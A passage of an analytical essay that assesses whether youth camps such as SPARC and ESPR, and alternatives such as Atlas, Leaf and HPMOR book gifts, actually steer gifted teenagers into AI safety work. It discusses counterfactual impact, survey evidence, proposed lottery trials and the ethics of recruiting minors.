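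The adjustment is even larger for FABRIC, since the vast majority of its alumni are still of student age. If four-fifths are, only about 80 are past university age.

A list compiled from public biographies would also be biased towards some careers. AI safety researchers often publish under their own names and may have colleagues who recognise the camp, so they have more reason than traders to mention it. Suppose 15 former students work in AI safety and 45 in trading, and two-thirds of the researchers but only a ninth of the traders mention the camp publicly. A search would find ten researchers and five traders, so safety would look twice as common as trading when it was a third as common. These numbers are invented, but a difference of this kind is likely.

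The camps could avoid both problems by recording what everyone who attended in a given year does now. They could publish the totals without naming anyone, to protect former students who were minors at the time and never agreed to have their careers followed. The reasons SPARC was hard for Open Philanthropy to assess in 2016 no longer apply to the earliest students, who are now around 30.

One year's students would be too few. If 4% of former students went into AI safety, a group of 30 would contain one or two of them on average, but would have a 29% chance (0.96³⁰) of containing none. With the 150 students from the first five years, that chance would fall to about 0.2%. The organisers would also have to trace nearly everyone, because people who had stayed in touch with the camp would be easier to reach and more likely to share its interests.

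Even a reliable rate would partly reflect whom SPARC admitted. If the organisers were as good at spotting future researchers as Christiano believed, a fair number of the students would probably have gone into some kind of research without it.

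## Do the camps change what their students go on to do?

The camps probably change what some students go on to do, but nobody appears to have published a study of how many, or of whether the change leads them into AI safety. SPARC and ESPR choose teenagers who are already exceptional, and many of them know about AI risk or effective altruism before they apply. Students like these often succeed anyway, and some would enter AI safety without attending a camp, so a list of successful alumni can't show what difference the camp made. The available evidence is personal accounts, a staff member's assessment of one summer, and surveys of people who mostly attended other programmes or none.

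### A worked example

If 5 of the 30 students at one camp later go into AI safety, and 3 of them would have done so even without the camp, its counterfactual effect is 2 people. An observer can count how many students went into AI safety but has to guess how many would have done so anyway. The table shows how much the result depends on that guess for a camp that costs $150,000, the top of SPARC's estimate for 2026.

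| Would have entered anyway | Added by the camp | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | $30,000 |
| 1 | 4 | $37,500 |
| 2 | 3 | $50,000 |
| 3 | 2 | $75,000 |
| 4 | 1 | $150,000 |
| 5 | 0 | No number of camps would be enough |

The visible result in every row is five former students working in AI safety. The cost per person climbs faster as the guess rises. Raising the guess from 0 to 1 adds $7,500, while raising it from 3 to 4 doubles the cost. A camp that looks for students already interested in AI is more likely to be near the bottom of the table, where a small error in the guess changes the cost most.

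The effect could even be negative. If six of the students would have entered AI safety without the camp, the field has one fewer person because of it. That is conceivable at SPARC, where students also meet people from trading firms.

An added person isn't always a gain for the field either. The evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters points out in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that someone equally good might otherwise have filled the same job. If that is true of one of the two people in the example, the field has gained only one person, and the cost is back to $150,000.

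The table also leaves out Christiano's broader aim, since a former student who becomes a more careful biologist because of SPARC would not appear in it.

### What former students say

Chen estimated that about a quarter of the life skills he used regularly came from SPARC, and the rest from mathematics contests and life in college dormitories. He had become quicker to drop activities that added little to his life. He also wrote more, which he thought was probably an indirect result of the camp. He said that many students who had attended both SPARC and MOP, the training camp for the American olympiad team, agreed that they had learned more at SPARC.

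Chen said SPARC had made him more willing to do unconventional things, such as essentially dropping out of high school to train for the IMO. If the camp did influence that decision, it had a large effect on his life, but led him further into contest mathematics rather than towards AI.

He was also unusual in having spent three summers at SPARC by the time he wrote this in 2016. He admitted that he had trouble noticing everything he had learned, because he had last lived without SPARC's influence so long ago. For the same reason, he could not easily know what he would have learned elsewhere. He warned in 2018 that both he and the camp had changed, so his claim about life skills is weak evidence about SPARC today.

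In *SPARC applications are now live*, a former student says that what mattered about the camp was meeting people of the same age who acted on its ideas. The student had read LessWrong frequently before attending and already knew many of those ideas. This is a believable account of how a camp could affect someone. It also illustrates the selection problem, because a teenager who reads a forum about rationality and AI in their spare time is unusually likely to work on those subjects later.

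A more sceptical former student spent two to four months thinking about how to measure ESPR's impact, and around 2018 drafted *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup*. It quotes another student, who had returned as a junior counsellor, as saying that ESPR taught smart people to avoid stupid mistakes. The counsellor thought the camp might have made many participants seriously consider options such as founding a start-up or working on AI alignment. The counsellor also thought effective altruism had probably affected the previous year's students more, because the counsellor remembered more material on existential risk that year.

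The draft's author had been a student and a junior counsellor at ESPR, but did not find this kind of praise persuasive. The author had searched the web for testimonials about "nonviolent communication", a method of handling conflict, and found equally glowing ones. The author expected to find such testimonials for almost any programme, regardless of how much it achieved.

Asking people what they would otherwise have done is of limited help. CFAR (2017), in *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, asked this of adults who had attended its workshops. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, thought there was a 10% to 50% chance that she would never have joined MIRI without CFAR. Her colleague Patrick LaVictoire guessed that CFAR's existence had raised his chance of working at MIRI from 30% to 60%, but said he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

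Taylor's range counts her as between 0.1 and 0.5 of an added researcher, so her uncertainty about her own life could change the cost per researcher by a factor of five. She was describing a decision she had made as an adult within the previous two years, whereas a 30-year-old looking back on a camp at 17 would have to imagine more than a decade of other choices.

### The European camp in 2017

Owen Shen's *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem* is an unusually candid assessment of a whole camp. Shen attended EuroSPARC as a student in 2016, then handled part of the admissions for ESPR 2017 and worked there as a counsellor. It gives Shen's own view, and other staff had different hopes for the camp.

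When the organisers asked students how glad they were to have attended the camp, 72% gave a score of 9 or 10 out of 10. Shen judged from survey data and personal impressions that about 67% of the students, or roughly 20, had gained something from it, and that about 17%, or roughly 6, had gained a lot related to effective altruism and rationality. These figures are rough, since 20 students at 67% implies a class of 30, while 6 at 17% implies 35.

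Most of the students who turned out well by this standard already knew about the ideas before the camp. Shen thought the same had been true in 2016, and was one such student. One explanation is that a camp helps students most when they already know about the ideas. Another is that these students would have become involved anyway, and the staff simply noticed them at ESPR.

When a reader asked which it was, Shen guessed that most of these students would not have become more involved without ESPR, because few of them lived near an active community. A participant from that summer said that they had already been involved and would have stayed involved without the camp, even with no community nearby, though ESPR might increase their contact with others who shared their interests. They suggested a survey to find out how common this was. Shen conceded that the question was hard to settle, and that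 a bias towards like-minded students had probably affected the original judgement.

In the post, Shen was less positive about what students learned, and found it "not clear" that they had gained much that was concrete. Several students said they had no idea how to explain the camp to their families. Shen attributed this partly to the broad curriculum, which made it harder for students to see what was important. The staff also disagreed about the camp's purpose. Shen had wanted students to become more involved in effective altruism and rationality, while others wanted them to explore many ideas playfully. That disagreement makes the camp hard to evaluate, because some staff would count a student's new interest in cryptography as a success and others would consider it irrelevant.

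In Shen's experience of admissions, some of the students the organisers had high hopes for did well and others didn't, and Shen suspected that the 20th-best candidate was not very different from the 50th. If so, the organisers could make a better study possible by choosing at random among a large group of applicants, without making the camp much worse.

### CFAR's count of its own alumni

CFAR ran ESPR in 2017 and that year also published a much larger attempt to trace its own influence. CFAR (2017) surveyed its alumni, who then numbered 894, and counted 159 of them (18%) as having an "increase in expected impact". This meant that they were on a high-impact path substantially better than their old one, and that CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR's own staff made these judgements and could count plans as well as achievements.

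Thirteen of the 159 qualified mainly through work for CFAR, SPARC or ESPR. Counting them may be reasonable if the work was valuable, but it is partly circular as evidence that CFAR's programmes were worthwhile. About half the alumni did not answer the survey, and around a quarter of those who did gave too little information for CFAR to judge. CFAR counted them as showing no increase, so the total may be too low.

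CFAR then looked more closely at 29 of its highest-impact alumni and dropped five whose paths it did not seem to have affected much. It asked the others what a "counterfactual you" would be doing, hoping the question would make it easier for them to give CFAR less credit. Of the 22 people it eventually profiled, 12 worked on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it was already a major focus for eight of them.

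That matches what Shen saw at ESPR. In CFAR's survey, too, 32% of the people already involved in effective altruism or rationality had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the others. CFAR warned that such differences did not establish a cause. If its programmes did cause the difference, they helped interested people commit, move faster or choose a better route, and rarely introduced anyone to AI safety. Teenagers might respond differently, since fewer of them have had time to develop an interest.

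In a 2015 study, CFAR followed workshop participants over time. *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* reports that the effect CFAR displayed most prominently on its website was a rise in life satisfaction of 0.17 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 57th. The study had no control group, because creating one would have meant turning away people who wanted to attend. The draft expresses concern about this, citing teaching slides from a research centre at MIT in which studies without random assignment found effects four or five times as large as a randomised trial did, or effects in the opposite direction.

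### Open Philanthropy's 2020 survey

The largest dataset on early contact with these ideas comes from a survey by Open Philanthropy, the camps' main funder. In late 2020, it asked people who were doing longtermist work or were interested in it, mostly on AI risk, biosecurity or the growth of effective altruism, what had led them there. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) responded.

Advisers in each field recommended people whose careers they expected to do a great deal of good. The organisers mainly wanted people they had first noticed, or come to think more highly of, since mid-2017. Some of the advisers worked for organisations that the survey asked about. Respondents received $200 for completing a form that was meant to take two hours but probably took closer to three. Of the respondents, 61% had studied at a university that Open Philanthropy ranked among the world's top 15.

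Eli Rose wrote in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the team did no significance tests and relied mostly on averages, graphs and written answers. This was defensible with so few people, but it leaves readers to judge which differences might be due to chance.

#### Age at first contact

Open Philanthropy reported that the median age at which respondents first heard of effective altruism or related ideas was 20, and that 27% had heard of them by 18. The mean was about 21¼. According to Rose's summary, 9% had heard of them by 16. The summary's "on average" figure of 20 is the median.

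Respondents also said at what age it would have been best for them to hear, and the mean and median answers were both about 16. Rose's summary puts this four years below the age at which they actually heard, 20. That is correct for the medians, but the means are about five years apart.

The median of 16 is approximate, because respondents answered in their own words and Open Philanthropy converted the answers into numbers. It coded "in high school" as 16 and "the earlier the better" as 12. Three people said they should have heard at birth. Leaving out the "earlier the better" answers raises the median only to 16.5, so coding them as 12 makes little difference. Many respondents explained that they would have liked to know about the ideas before choosing what to study at university.

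Only five people wished they had heard two to four years later than they did. Three of them had first heard at 18 or younger, about 6% of the roughly 53 people who had heard that early. Because that group is small, the true share among similar people could plausibly be between 2% and 15%.

#### People the survey could not reach

Almost everyone who answered the survey had stayed in the field. Rose called this a big limitation, because the survey recorded very little about people who had started towards this work and turned away, or who had never started. This seriously limits what the survey can show about early contact. Suppose 100 suitable people hear about AI risk at 16 and 10 of them eventually work on it, but 25 would have done so if they had first heard at 20. A survey of people in the field would find the 10 who were glad to have heard early and miss the 15 whom early contact had put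 off.

Respondents may also have misremembered their teenage selves. Someone who now cares deeply about existential risk can easily imagine having cared at 16. Rose thought that some might unconsciously want to seem as if they had always been sympathetic to the ideas, but still considered the answers a meaningful reason to view high school outreach more favorably. The answers are some evidence, since people know something about their own teenage interests, but most respondents were describing an experience they had never had. Nearly three-quarters of respondents first heard of the ideas after 18, so people don't need to hear of them early to end up in this work.

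#### CFAR and a proposed summer programme

CFAR was in a second tier of influences, along with OpenAI and LessWrong, that ranked near the top on some measures of impact but much lower on others. Open Philanthropy attributed CFAR's influence to its main workshops and its support for two MIRI programmes on AI safety, none of which was a camp for teenagers. Fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents put CFAR among the few things that had most increased their expected impact, but answers varied so much that it still ranked fourth when each respondent counted equally.

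Organisations and writings associated with rationality also drew more negative reactions than others, although some had a high net impact. The survey probably came too early to capture much influence from SPARC or ESPR. Someone who went to a camp at 17 in 2016 was only 21 in 2020, and Open Philanthropy found that people typically came to its advisers' attention two to four years after first hearing of the ideas.

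The survey also asked respondents whether proposed programmes would have been very useful to them personally. Open Philanthropy described one of these, a summer programme for high school students, as a way for students already "somewhat engaged" with effective altruism or longtermism to meet each other and learn more. SPARC and ESPR, by contrast, take many students with no such background and spend most of their time on other subjects. Respondents were also told to imagine that the programme was run reasonably well, so their answers measure demand for an idea rather than the results of a camp.

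### What the funders published

When it made its first SPARC grant, Open Philanthropy (2016) did not plan to ask what students did afterwards, and in later descriptions of the camp it expressed hopes rather than reporting results. In 2022, when it had already recommended $864,000 for SPARC, its entry published by Good Ventures still described only what the camp "could encourage" students to do. The entry for the 2024 exit grant does not mention results.

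Open Philanthropy may know more than it has published. Rose wrote that a fuller, private version of the 2020 survey report existed. Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety training programmes, not including SPARC or FABRIC's camps, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. A commenter on her article replied that the funder, now called Coefficient Giving, had done several detailed internal investigations of one of the programmes, MATS, and had never shared them publicly.

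A private evaluation can help a funder make better grants, but applicants, parents and other donors can't check it. *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* raised a separate concern that if a funder accepts weak evidence now instead of waiting two or three years for stronger evidence, a camp has little reason to run a study that might produce unfavorable results. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to the camps came about four years after the draft.

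### A lottery among borderline applicants

A lottery would give a much clearer answer. The organisers of a camp with 30 places could admit the 20 strongest applicants as usual, turn away those who are clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the next 30 applicants for the last ten places. Before the draw, those 30 applicants would report their career plans and what they already knew about AI risk. Researchers would contact them all again after one, five and ten years.

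Only chance would separate the 10 lottery winners from the 20 losers, so a large enough difference between them would be due to the offer of a place. Researchers would have to count everyone in the group the lottery put them in, including winners who never came, because people who turn down a place may differ from those who accept. They would also need to record which losers went to another camp, because a SPARC applicant who lost the draw and went to ESPR would make SPARC look less effective than it is.

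The main difficulty is sample size. *Power calculations*, a companion to the ESPR evaluation draft, estimates the smallest effect that a randomised trial could reliably detect. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, assuming a 90% chance of detecting a real effect of that size and a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no effect.

| Length of trial | If 20 students and 20 others answer each year | If 30 students and 60 others answer each year |
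|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 years | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 3 years | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 years | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The draft's author thought that three years might be enough to detect an effect large enough to justify ESPR's cost, then at least $150,000 a year. That is optimistic, because an effect of 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations would be very large for a camp of two weeks or less. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would require 526 people in each group, and detecting the 0.17 that CFAR reported for life satisfaction would require about 730. The author sensibly recommended deciding in advance what to measure and how large an effect would be worth the money.

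Careers are harder to study, because each person either enters AI safety or doesn't, and most don't. If *p*₁ is the share who enter after the camp and *p*₂ the share who would enter without it, the number needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 10.5 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 10.5 comes from the same 90% and 5% requirements. In the earlier example, 5 of 30 students entered the field and 3 would have done so anyway, so *p*₁ is 16.7% and *p*₂ is 10%. The formula gives about 540 people in each group. With two losers for every winner, as in the lottery above, the trial would need about 435 winners and 870 losers. If SPARC, ESPR and PAIR each gave ten places a year by lottery, finding enough winners would take more than 14 years, and the last winners would then need time to start a career.

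Even those shares may be too high. If the camps raise the proportion from 2% to 4%, the trial would need about 1,520 people in each group, far more than SPARC and FABRIC have ever taught.

A lottery could still answer smaller questions within a few years. The camps teach calibration, so researchers could ask winners and losers to make the same set of forecasts a year later and compare their Brier scores. Detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation would require only 85 people in each group. Researchers could also compare what the two groups chose to study at university, since many respondents to the 2020 survey said they would have chosen differently without the camp. Neither comparison would show that anyone had entered AI safety, but a large effect on careers would be less plausible if the camp changed neither forecasting skill nor choice of subject.

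A lottery would measure the effect on borderline applicants, who may respond differently from the strongest. A camp might do less for an IMO gold medallist who has plenty of other opportunities, or more if she can make better use of what she learns.

The camps could get some evidence sooner from applications they already have. Thomas-Walters suggested that AI safety programmes compare applicants just above the admission cut-off with those just below it, since the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. Researchers could trace many of their careers through public information. Organisers would need new consent or another legal basis to use old applications this way, particularly since many of the applicants were minors.

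SPARC's first five summers, from 2012 to 2016, would be the best place to start, because those students are now in their late twenties or older. If the organisers kept their rankings and could find ten people on each side of the admissions cutoff each year, they would have 50 in each group. By the same formula, that is enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 36% in the share who work on AI safety, but not the rise from 10% to 16.7% in the worked example. The comparison would at least test the boldest claims for the camp, without a ten-year wait for the result.

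## What other ways of reaching the same teenagers have been tried?

People who share the camps' concerns have also given gifted teenagers books, offered them large scholarships and taught them online. A set of books cost about $43 per student, while the Atlas Fellowship raised about $90,000 for each student in its first year and closed after its second. Leaf, a British nonprofit, followed up the teenagers from its 2023 residential programme, found the results disappointing and turned to online courses. Atlas and Leaf's residential programme both resembled SPARC and ESPR, so their disappointments suggest that the camps may disappoint too.

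### The 2012 plan to post books to students

When Muehlhauser estimated the cost of SPARC in 2012, he also planned to send lists of bright young students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press collection of essays about dangers to all of humanity. He also wanted to print the opening chapters of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) for leading mathematics and computer science departments. HPMOR is a free online novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. Muehlhauser thought it was one of the institute's best tools for reaching young mathematicians, because a surprising number of them already read it. He had no cost estimate for either plan.

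A reader of *Reaching young math/compsci talent* objected that mailing books to students might look like spam and would "likely send crank signals". Others in the discussion said they would at least open a book that came in the mail, even the Book of Mormon, and that a respected publisher would make this one look legitimate. One defender accepted that the sender would have a hidden agenda, but thought it reasonable to want people to think about catastrophic risks and considered this much less creepy than sending a Bible.

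The discussion then turned to how to get a free Book of Mormon. One commenter worried mainly that the church would keep their contact details forever and pester them. Another had asked for a copy and received only one follow-up call. When people later gave HPMOR to olympiad students, the problem was instead that hardly anyone followed up.

### Harry Potter for olympiad contestants

The effective altruist Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) grant report recommended $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of HPMOR to contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO) in Kyiv and the 2020 IMO in Saint Petersburg. A private donor funded the books instead while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still deciding.

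The organisers were to give the books to everyone who took part, about 650 people, although the report calls the recipients "winners" and "medalists". That works out at $43 per person for a four-volume hardcover set of about 2,000 pages. Yagudin also proposed including a leaflet from CFAR about effective altruism and rationality.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the recommendation, had two main reasons for it. He had noticed that many of the most capable people in his community had joined after reading HPMOR, including some of the fund's own managers and grant recipients. He also thought olympiad contestants were an ideal audience because they were very intelligent, had not yet chosen a university and could still change direction easily. He had been to several SPARC events and liked how altruistic and ambitious the students were.

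Habryka worked on LessWrong, which received operational support from CFAR, and he disclosed that this technically made him a CFAR employee. His first reason has a selection problem, because he estimated that hundreds of thousands of people had read HPMOR but generalised from the few who later turned up in his community. He was more cautious about the team because he did not know Yagudin and had no strong endorsement of him, and he called this the weakest link in the argument.

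One critic objected publicly and at length to the recommendation, seeing no evidence that this was among the best ways to spend $28,000 on the long-term future. If the aim was to interest contestants in effective altruism, the critic argued, there were cheaper books that were actually about it, and a link to a talk by the philosopher Peter Singer would be free. The critic also argued that olympiad contestants were the last people who needed to be taught reasoning, if that was the aim.

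Habryka answered that trying to persuade high school students to join the effective altruism community would be "actively bad". He wanted students to think better and to think about the long term, and he expected them to see the critic's alternatives as recruitment material. He disagreed that contestants had little to learn, because he had seen SPARC try to teach these skills to olympiad winners who lacked them. HPMOR was also a practical choice, because the contest organisers had read it and were happy to offer it as a prize. They would probably not have offered a book about effective altruism.

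The exchange also shows that the books were meant to lead students to the camps. Habryka preferred mathematics contests to other contests partly because SPARC and ESPR already existed as a next step for students inspired by the book. When Yagudin answered the complaint that HPMOR had little to do with effective altruism, he similarly said that the leaflet and the two camps would provide the connection. He also said that he had not approached the contests' organisers as an effective altruist, because of the reputational risk. The organisers may therefore have known less about the purpose of the gift than the fund's donors did.

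The pandemic disrupted the second half of the plan. *Samuel Beatty EGMO/IMO Reports*, the Samuel Beatty Fund's collection of accounts by Canadian contestants, lists the 2020 IMO as an online event, so nobody could hand out prizes in Saint Petersburg.

### A larger gift without a follow-up

Another Mikhail, Mikhail Samin, ran a bigger book project, and people have confused the two. Samin, who now runs two small AI safety nonprofits, raised money from the Russian public to print 21,000 copies of HPMOR in Russian. About 11,000 went to the campaign's backers. In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, he asked for ideas on how to use the rest. One of his own ideas was to offer them to students at a leading Russian school of machine learning, so that more people who understood the alignment problem would be in a position to help prevent an AI arms race.

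From December 2022, Samin sent copies of the book to winners of international and Russian olympiads in mathematics, computing, physics, biology and chemistry. Every recipient had asked for it, so the 2012 objection about spam did not apply. Many also received *The Precipice* or *Human Compatible*, two non-fiction books that deal openly with existential risk and AI. Delivery cost about $5 a copy, or roughly $7,500 for 1,500 students, not counting printing.

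Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, wrote that he had contact details for all the winners, including more than 60 medallists from the IMO and the International Olympiad in Informatics, but no time to use them. The only follow-up had been an email about the Atlas Fellowship to those still at school, a couple of whom became fellows.

In *I'm confused about this discrepancy between LessWrong and EA Forum*, a discussion of the post, two IMO medallists had opposite reactions. One saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers and doubted that olympiad medallists were an especially useful audience. The other, who had read HPMOR ten years earlier and entered AI safety partly because of it, thought the plan very reasonable. Samin claimed that almost everyone of Russian origin in AI safety had come to it through the book. That may be true,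 but HPMOR is so popular among mathematically minded Russians that many would have read it whatever career they chose.

Samin also denied Habryka's statement that Yagudin's team was coordinating with the people behind the Russian edition. Samin led that edition and said he had been surprised to learn of the grant, so his account is probably more reliable. In May 2026 he published data on how Russian olympiad winners rated HPMOR. These ratings can show whether the winners liked it, but not what they would have done without it.

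### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas tried to attract the same kind of student with money. Its 2022 launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, offered about 100 students a $50,000 scholarship and a free summer programme in the San Francisco Bay Area. Students from any country could apply if they were in high school or aged 14 to 19. Atlas also offered $500 to people who nominated successful candidates.

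Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, each provided $5 million for Atlas, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* entry. Open Philanthropy added $1.8 million in December 2022, and Good Ventures' *Atlas Fellowship* (2023) records another $2 million in April 2023. In total, Open Philanthropy recommended $8.8 million for Atlas in about 13 months, not far below the $9.95 million it recommended for SPARC and the European camps over eight years. Open Philanthropy hoped that Atlas would help students pursue "highly impactful careers".

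In 2022 Atlas ran five 11-day programmes for 111 fellows from 18 countries, more than three times as many students as SPARC teaches in a summer. The first $10 million comes to about $90,000 per fellow, which overstates the cost of each one because Atlas also promised $1,000 each to 500 finalists and set up a $1 million fund for fellows' projects, and it may not have spent all the money in the first year.

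A former SPARC student whom Atlas had rejected reached a similar figure, $80,000 to $90,000, in a critical post, *Atlas Fellowship*. The critic questioned why Atlas needed to offer $50,000 when SPARC and ESPR already attracted excellent students without paying them. The critic suggested that a $25,000 award might have drawn 80 to 90% of the same applicants, and that $5,000 to spend freely might have done just as well. Friends of the critic who were fellows said many recipients had parents who could pay for college anyway.

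Several fellows disagreed. One cited a poll in which only 7 of 50 to 60 respondents said their parents were already paying for everything, while 36 said a full scholarship would help their career or reduce their loans. Another commenter thought the poll was badly designed, since students might say yes hoping to get more money. Even fellows from richer families said the award was useful because they could spend it on tutors, conferences or a year of unpaid work, which most scholarships don't allow.

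A fellow who later worked for Atlas as a junior counsellor argued that the prize money let Atlas introduce AI risk to many olympiad students it never admitted. Applicants had to analyse an essay on AI risk and write a counterargument, and the prize gave them a strong reason to read the essay carefully. But a large prize also gives applicants a reason to pretend to be interested, which makes it harder to select those who really are.

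Atlas cut the award to $10,000 for 2023 and offered up to 100 places. That year's announcement, also called *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship*, lists a core programme much like the camps', covering rationality, markets, agency, mathematical modelling and integrity. The risk from artificial general intelligence was an elective, although Atlas's website promised a special focus on AI. Comparing the two years' applicants would be a good test of the critic's objection, because if both groups were equally strong, most of the original award was unnecessary.

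In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer announced that there would be no more programmes and gave three reasons:

- He had hoped to expand to hundreds of students a year, but funders were now unlikely to support that.
- The programme had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had initially hoped.
- AI was advancing so fast that he and other staff expected to do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

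FTX had collapsed a year earlier, which probably explains much of the first reason. The second is unusually strong evidence, because a founder writing to former students, parents and funders has an incentive to say that the programme worked. Vollmer said he decided after a thorough evaluation of the programme's effects. The third reason applies to the camps too, because some of their instructors could be doing AI safety research instead.

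### Leaf and Non-Trivial

Jamie Harris, a former schoolteacher who had also worked at a longtermist think tank, built Leaf around an explicit moral aim. In *Staff and mentors needed for Leaf programmes*, Harris described Leaf as helping exceptional teenagers explore how to "save lives, help others, or change the course of history". Its 2023 Changemakers Fellowship was a residential programme for 16- to 18-year-olds in the United Kingdom who wanted to work on pressing social issues.

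Leaf's 2024 review, *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, reports poor results from a follow-up of the 2023 fellowship. The camps do not appear to have published any disappointing results. The review also reports anecdotal evidence that some known risks of outreach to this age group were real, including that some teenagers felt overwhelmed. Leaf made residential programmes a lower priority and developed online fellowships on particular school subjects and causes, which had attracted many applicants. Participants reported that these courses had influenced their university and career plans.

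Leaf judged the residential programme by a rigorous follow-up, but based its early optimism about the online courses on applications, engagement and what students said about themselves, so the comparison doesn't show that online teaching works better. The residential programme might have looked just as promising by those measures. Online courses are easier to expand, though, so they could be the better choice even if each student gains less.

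By 2025 Leaf had more than 3,000 former course participants on its mailing list, several times as many as SPARC and FABRIC have taught. *What Leaf learned about cost effective talent development* also reports more than 2,500 clicks on newsletter links to other opportunities. Neither figure measures the courses' effect on participants' careers. By then Leaf had also opened its courses to students outside the United Kingdom and begun to charge fees, with free places for those who needed them.

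Non-Trivial, another programme for teenagers who want to work on important problems, reaches some of the same people. *Empirical data on how teenagers hear about EA* (Harris, 2023) examined 63 teenagers on Leaf's programmes who had heard of effective altruism. Their most common sources were Leaf itself, Non-Trivial and school. Leaf's presence on the list is expected, since these were its own students, but the overlap with Non-Trivial means that results can be counted more than once. If a student attends both and later goes to ESPR, all three programmes can list the same career as a success.

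Applicants may not understand a programme's moral purpose even when it is stated openly. One student found Leaf while looking for university summer courses and at first thought it was an ordinary Oxford summer school. The student had not heard of effective altruism and worked out what it meant only during the first days of the residential. After a talk there on pandemics, the student became interested in biomedical research and eventually chose it over medicine, though other circumstances also forced the decision.

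### How the methods compare with the camps

| Method | Students reached | Contact | Cost per student | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagudin's HPMOR prizes | about 650 planned | one long novel | $43 | IMO 2020 moved online |
| Samin's HPMOR gifts | 1,500 | books on request | about $5, plus printing | 6,000 copies left in January 2025 |
| Atlas | 111 in 2022 | 11 days, then an online community | about $90,000 raised | closed in November 2023 |
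| Leaf | over 3,000 by 2025 | mostly online courses | not comparable, as some pay fees | running in 2025 |
| SPARC | about 30 a year | 10 days | $3,300–$5,000 | running in 2026 |

The methods differ so much in cost that they need very different success rates to be equally good value. In the earlier worked example, SPARC added two people to AI safety for $150,000, or $75,000 each. To match that, Atlas's first $10 million would have had to add 133 people, more than its number of fellows. Atlas had wider aims than AI safety, but it seems very unlikely to have been good value by this measure.

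The HPMOR prizes cost $28,000, and would have needed to bring only one additional person among 650 contestants into AI safety to cost far less per additional person than SPARC. But an effect that small could not be detected in practice. If 1% of contestants would enter AI safety anyway, a trial able to detect one more in 650 would need about 95,000 people in each group, more than have ever competed at the IMO. A donor therefore has to decide on judgement alone whether a gift like this is worthwhile.

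Stricter selection did not reliably lead to better results. Atlas was extremely selective and still fell short of its founder's hopes. Leaf's online courses admit more people, and half of its 2025 finalists reported no contact in the previous three months with several well-known sources on effective altruism and rationality. Such students may be less likely to end up working on AI safety, but a course can make more difference to them than to a teenager who already reads LessWrong.

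How open the programmes were about their aims depended partly on who distributed the material. *Global Catastrophic Risks* has its subject on the cover, and Leaf can describe its own purpose. Yagudin, however, needed the approval of contest organisers, who liked HPMOR as a novel. HPMOR reached students whom a more explicit book probably could not have, but it gave them less idea of why someone had paid for it.

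Longer contact is not clearly better either. Someone who reads all 2,000 pages of HPMOR at 40 pages an hour spends 50 hours on it, well over the 24 to 30 hours of scheduled classes at SPARC. But readers don't meet other people through a book, and former students of the camps say they valued meeting people most. Atlas and Leaf's residential programme both brought students together, but achieved less than their organisers had hoped.

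In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy asked people who already work in the field how to attract others very similar to themselves. The 126 who answered gave very diverse advice, and no single kind of outreach stood out.

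## Is it right to recruit minors into a cause?

Teaching 16- and 17-year-olds about AI risk and effective altruism is easy to defend, but steering their careers towards those causes without telling them or their parents is much harder. Some of what SPARC's organisers and funders told donors comes close to describing this. The most serious failure on record was a more ordinary one, in 2017, when the European camp let a man work with its students even though some staff already considered him manipulative.

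People sympathetic to the camps have made many of the best objections. In September 2020 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris started a long discussion on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, with his post *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers* (Buck, 2020). He argued that the movement had become too pessimistic about reaching school students and gave SPARC and ESPR as promising examples. Several people who replied had taught teenagers, and two had close ties to ESPR.

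### Are teenagers easier to persuade?

Buck wrote that younger people could be easier to "convert" because they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting, and he listed this as an advantage. The critics object to recruiting minors for nearly the same reason. If a recruiter would fail with a 25-year-old but succeeds with a 16-year-old, the quality of the reasoning can't explain the difference.

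Several readers disliked the word "convert". One called it especially dangerous when applied to high school students, because cults and near-cults had arisen in communities close to effective altruism. Buck answered that it was standard marketing terminology. Another reader pointed out that a conversion in marketing is a specific action, such as a purchase, and that the word sounded religious here because there was no such action.

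Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher who teaches at ESPR, made the moral objection in the same discussion. He is a former student who went into AI safety, having first attended ESPR at 17. He described the camp as incredibly positive and thought it had significantly increased the good he would do in his life. Even so, outreach to school students felt more ethically questionable to him than outreach to undergraduates, because school students are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. He admitted that the line between the two groups was somewhat arbitrary.

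One commenter replied that teenagers will absorb somebody's values anyway, so effective altruists might as well offer theirs with care. Nanda disagreed, because teenagers don't normally face influence that is so strong and deliberate. Another commenter, Linch, added that the values people associate with effective altruism are "more totalizing" than most alternatives. A student who accepts them may feel they apply to her career, her savings and her free time.

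Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about an earlier programme in schools, argued that good students work hard to make authority figures like them, so they may endorse a view enthusiastically without holding it firmly. Neither side may notice, since the teacher hears agreement and the student may feel sincere until she goes home. This is also a reason to discount enthusiastic feedback from the last day of a camp.

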